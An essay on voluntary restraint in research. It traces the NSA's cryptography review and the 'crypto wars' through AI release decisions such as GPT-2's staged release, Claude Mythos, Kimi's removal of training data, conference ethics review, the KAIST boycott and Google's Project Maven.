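In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium with several papers on cryptography. He warned that publishing such work might break arms export laws. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that Meyer gave only a home address but worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's new director, denied that it was trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted alone.

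Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was probably legal, but that if a court disagreed, the university couldn't pay his fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer also advised against letting graduate students take the risk. On 10 October Hellman presented two students' work while they stood beside him on the stage, and the government took no action.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered him to keep the invention secret or face up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office gave no reasons and mentioned no right of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap device that scrambled telephone calls. After public protests, officials lifted both orders within the year.

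In a May 1978 memorandum, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get permission before disclosing privately developed ideas about cryptography. The memorandum wasn't binding, so researchers still couldn't be sure they were safe.

### Inman's appeal

Inman had practical reasons to worry. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the NSA couldn't break, discover from published work that their existing codes were weak, or learn to attack American codes. Some American equipment still in use dated from shortly after the Second World War, and new theory could make it obsolete early.

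An internal panel gave Admiral Inman three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask for voluntary cooperation. He tried for a law first. The NSA drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive papers for up to five years, but the bill had no prospect of passing Congress. Inman also went to California to talk to researchers. At Berkeley the faculty argued with him for an hour, until a vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked them what they would do if Inman was telling the truth. They then began to discuss compromises.

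In 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He warned that unrestricted publication could damage national security and asked for a dialogue. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with money from the NSF. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer.

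None of the members sought a security clearance for this work, so they couldn't check whether secrecy was necessary. They accepted the need for it as a working hypothesis but rejected compulsory review, partly because they thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

### How the review worked

In 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. The NSA would consult the professional societies and announce the subjects on which it wanted to see papers. Authors would send the agency any manuscript on those subjects when they submitted it to a journal. The NSA could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who objected could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal would have to accept the result.

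Breit's wartime committee was in a much stronger position than the NSA, because editors sent it papers and wouldn't print them without its approval. The NSA relied on authors to submit their papers themselves, and authors lost nothing by not doing so.

Sources disagree about how many researchers submitted papers. Pierce's *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984) calls the scheme a failure and quotes a judgment that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Wallerstein counts about 46 papers by 1982. The field then published fewer than 100 papers a year, so if the scheme had been running for eighteen months, at least 30% of papers went through it. This is a respectable share for a request that carried no penalty for refusing. But there could still have been up to a 70% chance that a dangerous paper would not be reviewed, assuming its author was as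 likely as others to submit it.

The NSA thought only two of the 46 papers had implications for national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. It still worried about what it called a "blockbuster" paper, one so far ahead of existing knowledge that its publication alone could do serious damage. It also disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals, since an author's colleagues might already have copies. Hellman similarly said that under a compulsory system, researchers who couldn't publish a paper would give a hundred talks about it before submitting it.

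### Davida's dissent

Davida was the only member of the study group to vote against the proposal. In a minority report, he argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working code systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

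The government never made review of academic cryptography compulsory, so Davida's prediction was wrong, but the fear was reasonable. Pierce reports that the NSA responded to poor cooperation by threatening to enforce restrictive laws. In August 1982 federal departments used the export rules to force more than a hundred unclassified papers out of an optical engineering conference in San Diego.

Most researchers who cooperated gave up very little. The NSA reviewed a paper while the journal did, so publication wasn't delayed, and the author could ignore the agency's advice. MIT was already sending its cryptography papers to the agency when it sent them to other experts for comment. Hellman, who had fought the NSA in public, voted for the scheme because he had come to accept that the agency had a legitimate interest. Cooperation could also help researchers. When the government put a secrecy order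 on one of Shamir's patent applications, the NSA helped get it lifted.

Other researchers objected to giving an intelligence agency any say over academic work, and were most suspicious when money was involved. In 1980 the NSA offered to take over funding a proposal by Adleman, who feared that the agency would then classify the results. The NSF funded the work instead, but asked Adleman to give officials up to sixty days to review any result that might need classification before he released it. MIT objected to similar terms for Rivest and negotiated different wording.

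Researchers who wanted to cooperate also had trouble finding out what to avoid. Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which topics were sensitive, and its staff wouldn't tell him. A list would have shown foreign governments where to look. The Berg letter, by contrast, could name dangerous experiments because naming them didn't make them easier to do.

### Export controls, PGP and the courts

Alongside the voluntary scheme, the government had a compulsory system for products. It classed encryption devices and software as munitions, so a company needed a licence to export them. National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) explains that most products with keys longer than 40 bits stayed on the munitions list. Every extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. The table assumes a machine that tries a billion keys a second:

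| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |

The 56-bit key belonged to the Data Encryption Standard, which the government adopted in 1977 and banks used widely. The NSA had wanted 48 bits but compromised with IBM, the standard's designer. The NSA thus influenced the codes people used far more by helping to set a standard than by reviewing papers.

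The NSA defended the export rules in a letter that *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992) published in full. The agency said it approved over 90% of the licence applications that the State Department referred to it. But this figure leaves out products that companies had already weakened to get a licence, and those they never tried to export.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email with 128-bit keys. It soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal investigators spent three years considering whether to charge Zimmermann with exporting munitions without a licence. According to Secure Messaging Apps, a website about private communication, Zimmermann responded by having MIT Press publish the program's source code, its human-readable text, as a book. The export rules exempted publications,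 so anyone could buy the book abroad and type or scan the program back into a computer. The government dropped the case in 1996.

In 1993 the White House had also proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls strongly but leave a copy of each chip's key with two government agencies, so that investigators with legal authority could listen. Nearly all the public comments opposed the chip. The government made it a voluntary standard anyway, but few people wanted it.

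Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence, and he challenged the export rules in court. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. A panel of appeal judges agreed in May 1999, but their court withdrew the decision to rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* never became a binding appellate precedent. In 2000 a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government could still regulate it if its interest was strong enough.

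By then the government was already loosening the controls. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's rules. In September 1999 it announced that it would relax the controls much further, and from January 2000 companies could export most retail encryption products of any key length after a technical review. The new rules also let people export most publicly available source code.

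Patti (2026), in *RIP George Davida, veteran of the original crypto wars*, credits this freedom to four people: Davida protected research, Hellman protected discussion, Zimmermann protected distribution and Bernstein protected publication. They mattered, but they also had powerful commercial allies. A report by a panel of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 1994) lists Apple, AT&T, IBM and Microsoft among the customers for RSA's signature technology by 1991. Landau (2014), in *Under the Radar*, finds that the NSA also changed course from the mid-1990s, helping with private cryptography instead of delaying it and backing looser export rules. The agency had come to see secure private networks as part of national security.

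### Did restraint do any good?

The review scheme delayed almost nothing. The National Research Council says that the NSA asked for only a few changes over the years and that the scheme had no lasting chilling effect on academic research. It describes the scheme as still in effect in 1996, but Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The procedure may have survived on paper after most authors had forgotten it. But in 1989, after a paper on codes circulated despite official objections, Davida told *The New York Times* that the agency had "bullied the academic community".

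Publication also didn't do the damage Inman had expected. He later said that people took up the new methods more slowly than he had expected, because there was no demand for them outside governments. So less foreign traffic was encrypted than the NSA had projected. Even Google didn't encrypt Gmail by default until 2010. Hellman adds that people who do use strong codes often make mistakes that let an intelligence agency read their messages.

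The benefits were large. RSA came to protect most encrypted internet traffic, including payments. Inman eventually changed his mind and told Corrigan-Gibbs that, looking back, he would have wanted to know how quickly researchers could make the new systems available. He was thinking of incidents such as the theft of F-35 fighter design data, which better private security might have prevented.

We should be a little careful about this verdict, because the harms are harder to see than the benefits. Intelligence agencies rarely disclose which messages they can no longer read. Hellman also regrets how he made the decision. He recalls that in the heat of the dispute he stopped asking what was right and thought about the impact he could have. The researchers were right about cryptography, but the same ambition could lead someone to publish a result that really is dangerous.

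### How far the lesson carries to AI

Strong cryptography mainly protects the people who use it. If a bank and a foreign ministry both adopt better encryption, both become safer, and the main losers are eavesdroppers. AI capabilities have more mixed effects. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and the result depends on who is faster. So the good outcome of publishing RSA is weak evidence that publishing an AI method or model will turn out well.

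RSA was also useful to anybody with a computer as soon as they understood it. Someone who reads about a better way to train frontier models still needs the chips, so governments can limit its use by controlling access to them, which the NSA could never do with cryptography. The closest thing to PGP in AI is an open-weight model, because punishing whoever released either one doesn't remove the copies.

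A voluntary review of AI papers would be much harder to run. In 1982, Wallerstein doubted that the NSA's arrangement would transfer easily to other sciences, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and the NSA had the expertise to judge their papers. AI has far more researchers and papers. Most of the papers are harmless, and a small improvement in efficiency may look as innocent as Rivest's grant proposal did.

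The most valuable work might never reach the reviewers. Academic cryptographers wanted to publish, which gave the NSA a chance to ask for changes. A frontier company can use a discovery in its next model without writing a paper, and often has a commercial reason to keep it secret. In that case, reviewing papers would not slow the company, though it might slow its competitors.

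## Withholding AI papers and models, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

The inventors of RSA had nothing left to hold back once they had published their method. But AI developers can publish a paper about a model and keep the trained model, its data or its code to themselves. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, and AI researchers have argued ever since about what to release.

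### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. The model could continue a given opening for several paragraphs, and on familiar topics about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. The company published a technical paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset.

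OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce its work. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the problem. In May it adopted what it called staged release, which meant publishing a family of models gradually, from small to large, and studying the effects after each step. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, give the sizes:

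| Release in 2019 | Parameters |
| --- | --- |
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger versions before OpenAI released them to the public. At Cornell University, researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI gave the small increase between the last two as one reason for releasing the full model. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute found that people could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for several ideologies, including jihadism and white supremacy.

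OpenAI also built a detector, but nine months of work had not produced a reliable defence. The detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one article in a hundred were fake (both figures are invented), then out of 10,000 articles it would flag 95 of the 100 fakes and 495 genuine articles. About 84% of the flagged articles would be genuine.

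OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. We can learn little from this, because the danger may have been small from the start. By November other developers had released larger language models, so holding back the last version no longer protected anyone. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

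### Two students and $50,000

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, had published their own copy of the full model in August. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI hadn't released its dataset, so they rebuilt it by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. The copy did about as well as the original on most of their tests. Their dataset was even more popular than the model, with nearly 500,000 downloads a month according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

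The students argued that withholding GPT-2 made sense only if copying it was difficult, and they had just found it fairly easy. They also thought that large language models were the best available tool for detecting text written by other models, so releasing one would help defenders.

Others made copies and kept them private. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to release a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Leahy's copy may have been worse than the original, but in *Addendum*, a post about the decision, Leahy reasoned that somebody could still use it to get to a better model with a good deal less compute.

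So several groups showed restraint, but one release was enough to make the model public, as the unilateralist's curse would lead us to expect.

Withholding a model therefore delays public access to an equivalent by roughly the time the next team needs to build one, provided that team is willing to publish. For GPT-2 this was about six months. A leak can make the delay much shorter. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022 by offering it through a hosted service. The weights leaked 12 days later.

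High training costs lengthen the delay by reducing the number of teams that can reproduce a withheld model. But the remaining teams are well funded and already working on similar models, which helps explain why open-weight models still lag behind closed ones by only months.

OpenAI also found it hard to learn how long its delay would be useful. Solaiman and colleagues write that they were largely unable to find out how other groups' copies were progressing, because laboratories keep unpublished results private and it wasn't always clear whom to ask. They recommended that AI laboratories set up ways to talk before publishing. A laboratory that knows a rival is a month from releasing the same thing can then end a useless delay, and two laboratories that both want to wait can reassure each other that they will.

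Acting too early can also do harm, because people who remember one false alarm may ignore the next. When the full model came out on 5 November, the technology news site The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) mocked the original warning. Jack Clark, who helped announce GPT-2 and later moved to Anthropic, revisited the decision in an essay five years later. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark's conclusion that someone can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right.

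### What to release, when and to whom

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point out that developers can vary the content of a release (a paper, code, data or a working model), its timing, and its distribution. Much of the argument in 2019 was about whether OpenAI should have released GPT-2, but OpenAI varied all three. It gave everyone the paper and a small model immediately, gave four partners the larger models under contract, and gave everyone else the larger models later.

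Whittlestone and Ovadya also try to explain why reasonable people disagreed so strongly. Some worried most about misuse, and others about a few rich laboratories controlling the technology. Some doubted that withholding a model would work if others could build it. People also disagreed about the future, and somebody who expects much more dangerous systems soon may want to practise restraint on a harmless one. That last argument looks stronger now than it did in 2019, when it depended entirely on a forecast.

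They suggest assessing the risks before the research begins, as hospital committees do when they review proposed studies on patients. They concede that this is difficult in AI, where researchers often develop general abilities that people can use for almost anything. Another possibility is prepublication review, in which colleagues discuss the likely harms of finished work before it is released. Google was already doing something like this in 2019, considering how large the benefits and risks were and whether the work was new.

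A company that reviews its own work may let commercial interests affect its conclusions. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report on large general-purpose models, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Outside examiners would then no longer depend on the developer for access, so they could publish unflattering results without worrying about losing it.

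For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed AI researchers about reviewing and sharing research in September and October 2019, just before the last GPT-2 release. They wrote to 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise prepublication review, 20% of them strongly. While 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought they must always share the trained model.

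These answers suggest that OpenAI did not break a firm rule by publishing a paper without the model. But the question about review asked only whether institutions should hold serious discussions about the ethics of publication, and someone could agree while still objecting to anybody having the power to stop a paper. The 17% who replied may also have been unusually interested in the subject, although Zhang and colleagues found no worrying signs of bias when they compared respondents with non-respondents.

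### Conferences as gatekeepers

In 1940 an editor could keep a physics paper from most readers by not printing it. The nearest equivalent to that editor in AI is a major conference such as NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), where acceptance can help a researcher's career. In 2020 NeurIPS began to require every paper to include a broader impact statement covering possible harms as well as benefits. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethics advisers to examine.

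*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of authors effectively declined to write one, usually by saying that it wasn't applicable. The rules allowed this for very theoretical work, and it happened in a quarter of theory papers, compared with 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2.

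In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read 300 of the statements. Some authors listed only benefits. Others wrote that the consequences would depend on how people used the work, which made them difficult to discuss. The instructions were confusing, because one page said that reviewers could not reject a paper solely for its statement, while another said that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds. In a small survey that Nanayakkara and colleagues cite, most researchers had spent less than two hours on their statements.

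An author had little to gain from describing a serious danger and might lose a publication, although Zhang and colleagues report that NeurIPS rejected only four of 9,467 submissions on ethical grounds that year. Some authors took the requirement seriously, and Ashurst and colleagues think it could have worked better with clearer guidance and incentives.

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. Authors now fill in a checklist that asks, among other things, whether the paper discusses its positive and negative effects on society. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical methods, answers "No" and explains that it mentions a benefit but no harms. The answer is honest, and the method is probably harmless. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that the checklist is long and tedious and teaches researchers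 to see ethics as bureaucracy.

The ethics review still exists, but a paper reaches it only if someone flags a problem during the technical review. NeurIPS (2023) counted 502 flagged papers that year, or 3.77% of submissions, down from 4.37% the year before. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions in 2025. At the 2023 rate, about 810 of them would be flagged. The ethics flag is optional on the ICML reviewers' form printed in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

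Ethics reviewers also look mainly for other kinds of harm. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) list eight areas, including privacy, discrimination, environmental impact, and safety and security. A reviewer might question a tool for cyberattacks under safety and security. But none of the eight covers how quickly a paper might help others build more capable AI, so reviewers might not flag a new training method.

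NeurIPS (2026) promises not to label flagged submissions publicly, and if a paper is accepted, its authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews. This protects people from unfair suspicion, since a flag only marks a possible problem. It also means that colleagues may never hear about a serious concern, which weakens the reputational penalty that a professional norm depends on.

Even a strict conference couldn't keep a result secret, because many authors post their papers online first. Rejecting a paper that is already online denies its author some prestige but doesn't stop others from reading it. Nanayakkara and colleagues mention a team that analysed 35 of the 2020 impact statements before NeurIPS had published its proceedings.

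### A rule that almost nobody follows

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, every major academic publisher told authors to disclose any use of AI in preparing their papers. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, say the publishers did this within months, faster than they had ever adapted before. Three years later, AI use was widespread, but only 1–2% of papers disclosed any in the fields where researchers had measured disclosure.

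Castellacci and colleagues blame the incentives. In one study, readers who learned that an author had used AI rated the manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. An author who stays silent avoids the lower rating and probably won't be caught, because editors can't reliably recognise text written with AI. In the terms of the two-laboratory games, the chance of detection is close to zero, so no penalty of ordinary size will make authors disclose.

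Authors give up much less by disclosing that they used a writing tool than by withholding a discovery. If they won't disclose, a journal that asks them to report their own dangerous results shouldn't expect many to comply. But leading journals have changed researchers' behaviour before. Researchers at first resented having to register clinical trials in advance, but within about a decade registration had become a mark of quality, largely because the best journals required it. Editors could check whether a trial was registered, but they can't check whether an author privately used a chatbot.

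### Claude Mythos and the defenders' head start

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI, by contrast, had shared GPT-2 with a few partners mainly so that they could study it.

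In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unsure how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice. If other developers stayed on trend, they would catch up in exploitation by about November. OpenAI gained about as much time by withholding GPT-2, although Mythos was far more expensive to copy.

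Anthropic itself shortened the wait on 9 June, when it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) explains that safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This approach withholds a dangerous ability while letting customers use the rest of the model. It works only while the company runs the model on its own computers and the safeguards can detect dangerous requests that users have disguised.

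According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the Commerce Department then used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A company can release a model more cautiously than the law requires, but the government may still decide that it wasn't cautious enough.

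Defenders had a head start, but few of the flaws on Anthropic's public list of those found by AI were marked as fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which puts the fixed share at about 4%. Maintainers may have repaired some flaws without anyone updating the list, and they may have dealt with the worst ones first. Still, delaying a model's release protects people only if they use the time to write and install repairs, and the AI was finding flaws much faster than people were fixing them.

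### Leaving the dangerous material out

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried another approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. It planned to publish the model's weights, so it could not count on safeguards that sit between the user and the model. Instead it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) gives the results on a hacking test:

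| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Its predecessor | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without it | 81% |

Removing the material doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% of the test to 19%. But the model still gained 48 points over its predecessor, instead of 57.5, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which no developer wants to remove. The weights have been public since 4 November, so someone could train the model further on the missing material, much as the Middlebury researchers adapted GPT-2 for propaganda.

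The removal may still stop attackers who don't know how to retrain a model, and it required little of Moonshot. It is also a rare case of a company deliberately making a model worse at something the company could have advertised.

### Safety or profit?

A company that keeps a model or a method to itself may be protecting the public or its own profits. In 2019, critics suspected OpenAI of a third motive, publicity. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the researcher Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding GPT-2 might be a disingenuous way to create hype. The digital-rights group EFF also criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. A month after the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI said it would add a profit-making arm, which is unlikely to have reassured its critics.

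Outsiders have to infer a company's motives from what it does. A company that fears misuse can let independent examiners test the model under contract, publish what it learns about the dangers, and say what would make it release the model. OpenAI did most of this with GPT-2. A company guarding a trade secret has reason to keep examiners out and no reason to set a release date. By this standard, Moonshot's decision looks motivated by safety, since the company gave away the weights and accepted a lower score.

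Mythos Preview is harder to classify. Anthropic put off selling a powerful product to the general public, which presumably cost it money. But telling the world that a model is too good at hacking to release is excellent advertising, and the selected organisations were potential customers. Anthropic could easily have acted out of both caution and commercial interest. Epoch AI's finding is more useful than guesses about Anthropic's sincerity, because it confirms from public evidence that at least part of the claimed danger was real.

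A company that keeps a training method secret, for whatever reason, can still use it, so secrecy somewhat slows the spread of the technology but does not slow development at the frontier.

### Openness and restraint

One argument for openness is that anyone with a model's weights can test it for biases and weaknesses without asking permission or signing an agreement, and can publish the results without fear of losing access. Openness can also help defenders, as the Brown students argued. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic chooses which defenders get the model, and a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may have to wait for someone else to report its flaws.

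Supporters of restraint reply that computer-security researchers have long told software makers about flaws before telling the public, to give the makers time to fix them. They also point out that a developer who withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but can't take them back once they are published. This seems to me the strongest consideration when the possible harm is severe and defenders have something specific to do with the time. Mythos Preview met both conditions, at least in principle, but GPT-2 didn't clearly meet either, because its most likely misuse was spam and nobody could reliably detect its text even after nine months.

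Restraint does less to address the worry about power. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that reduced openness could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. Even short delays can create a lasting advantage, because developers keep producing new models and each one can start a new delay. If a company always gives its chosen partners a model six months before everybody else, those partners stay six months ahead.

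## Researchers who refused: the KAIST boycott and Project Maven

AI researchers can sanction an institution without any law by refusing to work for it or collaborate with it. Skilled researchers are scarce, so an institution that loses them has to pay more for replacements, wait for them, or do worse research. Refusal works only if researchers know what the institution is doing and enough of them take part.

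The best-known refusals concern weapons, on which many AI researchers had already taken a public position. In July 2015 thousands of them signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. They argued that such weapons, unlike nuclear ones, would need no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials, so every major military power could mass-produce them cheaply. If that's right, inspectors have no material like plutonium to track, and expertise is one of the few things a weapons programme might run short of, though it could manage without most of the world's experts. More than a hundred founders of AI and robotics companies backed the call in a second letter in 2017. Both letters were appeals for action by the United Nations or its members, and neither included a threat of penalties.

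### The KAIST boycott

On 20 February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. The Korea Times reported that the centre would join a global competition to develop autonomous arms. According to Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots each wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin. Neither got a reply, as far as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell knew. Walsh waited two weeks and then proposed a boycott.

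In *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018) said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it. They would end the boycott once Shin assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The organisers counted 56 signatories from 30 countries, although the published list has 57 names. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI.

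*AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reports that the letter became public on 4 April and that Shin issued a statement the next day. The researchers called off the boycott on 9 April, after Shin had said that KAIST did not intend to develop "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". He also promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

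A few dozen people could do this partly because they were eminent and KAIST valued its international standing. They also risked very little, since none of them depended on KAIST for a salary and giving up a visit to South Korea is much easier than giving up a job. They asked for something KAIST could grant without closing the centre. Walsh didn't object to all military AI, and told Times Higher Education that clearing minefields was a perfect job for a robot (*Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off*, 2018).

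KAIST gave up less than the headlines suggested. *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* (Park, 2018) reports that the university said it would keep working with Hanwha and continue its defence research. The centre's four main tasks were a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, pilot training and object tracking.

Outsiders could not check Shin's promise, and neither it nor the letter provided for inspections. Software that tracks a moving object might help a rescue drone or aim a gun, and Hanwha's own engineers could add the gun later. Russell told Hsu that the promise was the best outcome the researchers could expect short of KAIST repudiating the contract, and that many signatories thought they would have to monitor KAIST's work. If outsiders had a 5% chance of discovering a breach (an invented figure), the penalty needed to deter one in the two-laboratory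 prisoner's dilemma would be more than 20, while the highest payoff in that game was 4.

### Google's contract with the Pentagon

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, used AI to label objects in drone footage. Google signed an 18-month contract that September and kept it quiet until journalists revealed it in March 2018. According to Fortune (2018), more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces part of the letter. The signatories wanted a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology", and warned that the project would make it harder for Google to compete for talent.

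On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. It then published AI principles, pledging not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The employees got much of what they had asked for, but Google let the contract run until March 2019 instead of cancelling it, and continued to look for other military work in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

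The Intercept (2019) reports that Google had told employees the contract was worth only $9 million, while leaked messages showed executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. If each resignation cost Google $2 million in recruitment and delay (again an invented figure), a dozen would cost $24 million, more than the contract but less than a tenth of the revenue executives hoped for in a year. So the resignations alone probably didn't make refusal worthwhile for Google. The prospect of more resignations, difficulty in hiring and bad publicity presumably mattered too.

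Google's withdrawal did not end Maven. A Google executive told staff by email that another technology company would take over the work and would use Google's ordinary cloud computers for some of it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* identifies Palantir, a data-analysis company, as the project's main industry partner since shortly after Google left. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) instead says that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone analysis. Both accounts could be right if several companies shared the work.

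By May 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion, over a hundred times the value of Google's. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon made Palantir's software a programme of record, which gives it stable funding. Outsiders also found it harder to see what Maven was doing. Lawfare notes that the project became exempt from freedom-of-information requests not long after the controversy at Google.

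The pledge on weapons didn't last either. Google removed it from its public principles in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it. The protest changed one company's policy for a while, but employees had no power to preserve that policy once managers wanted to change it.

### Why competitors undercut a refusal

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that researchers who refuse military work bear the cost themselves while less restrained competitors take the business. They illustrate this with a small model. Each organisation chooses a level of restraint, *r*, between 0 and 1, while its competitors' average restraint is *R*. With their default numbers, its payoff is:

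0.8 × (1 − *r*) × *R* + 0.3*r* − 0.6*r*²

The first term is the advantage from accepting military work, which is larger when competitors decline it. The second is the reputational benefit of restraint, and the third is the loss from restraint. The organisation does best by setting *r* to (0.3 − 0.8*R*) ÷ 1.2, or to zero if that is negative. If competitors show no restraint, its best choice is 0.25. If all organisations reason this way, each chooses 0.15. Restraint by one organisation thus makes the work more attractive to the others, much as Google's departure left an opening for Palantir.

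The numbers are only illustrative, and the opposite can also happen. An organisation may find it easier to accept a contract after its competitors have accepted similar ones, because its staff and customers have fewer alternatives. Google was in this position in 2026.

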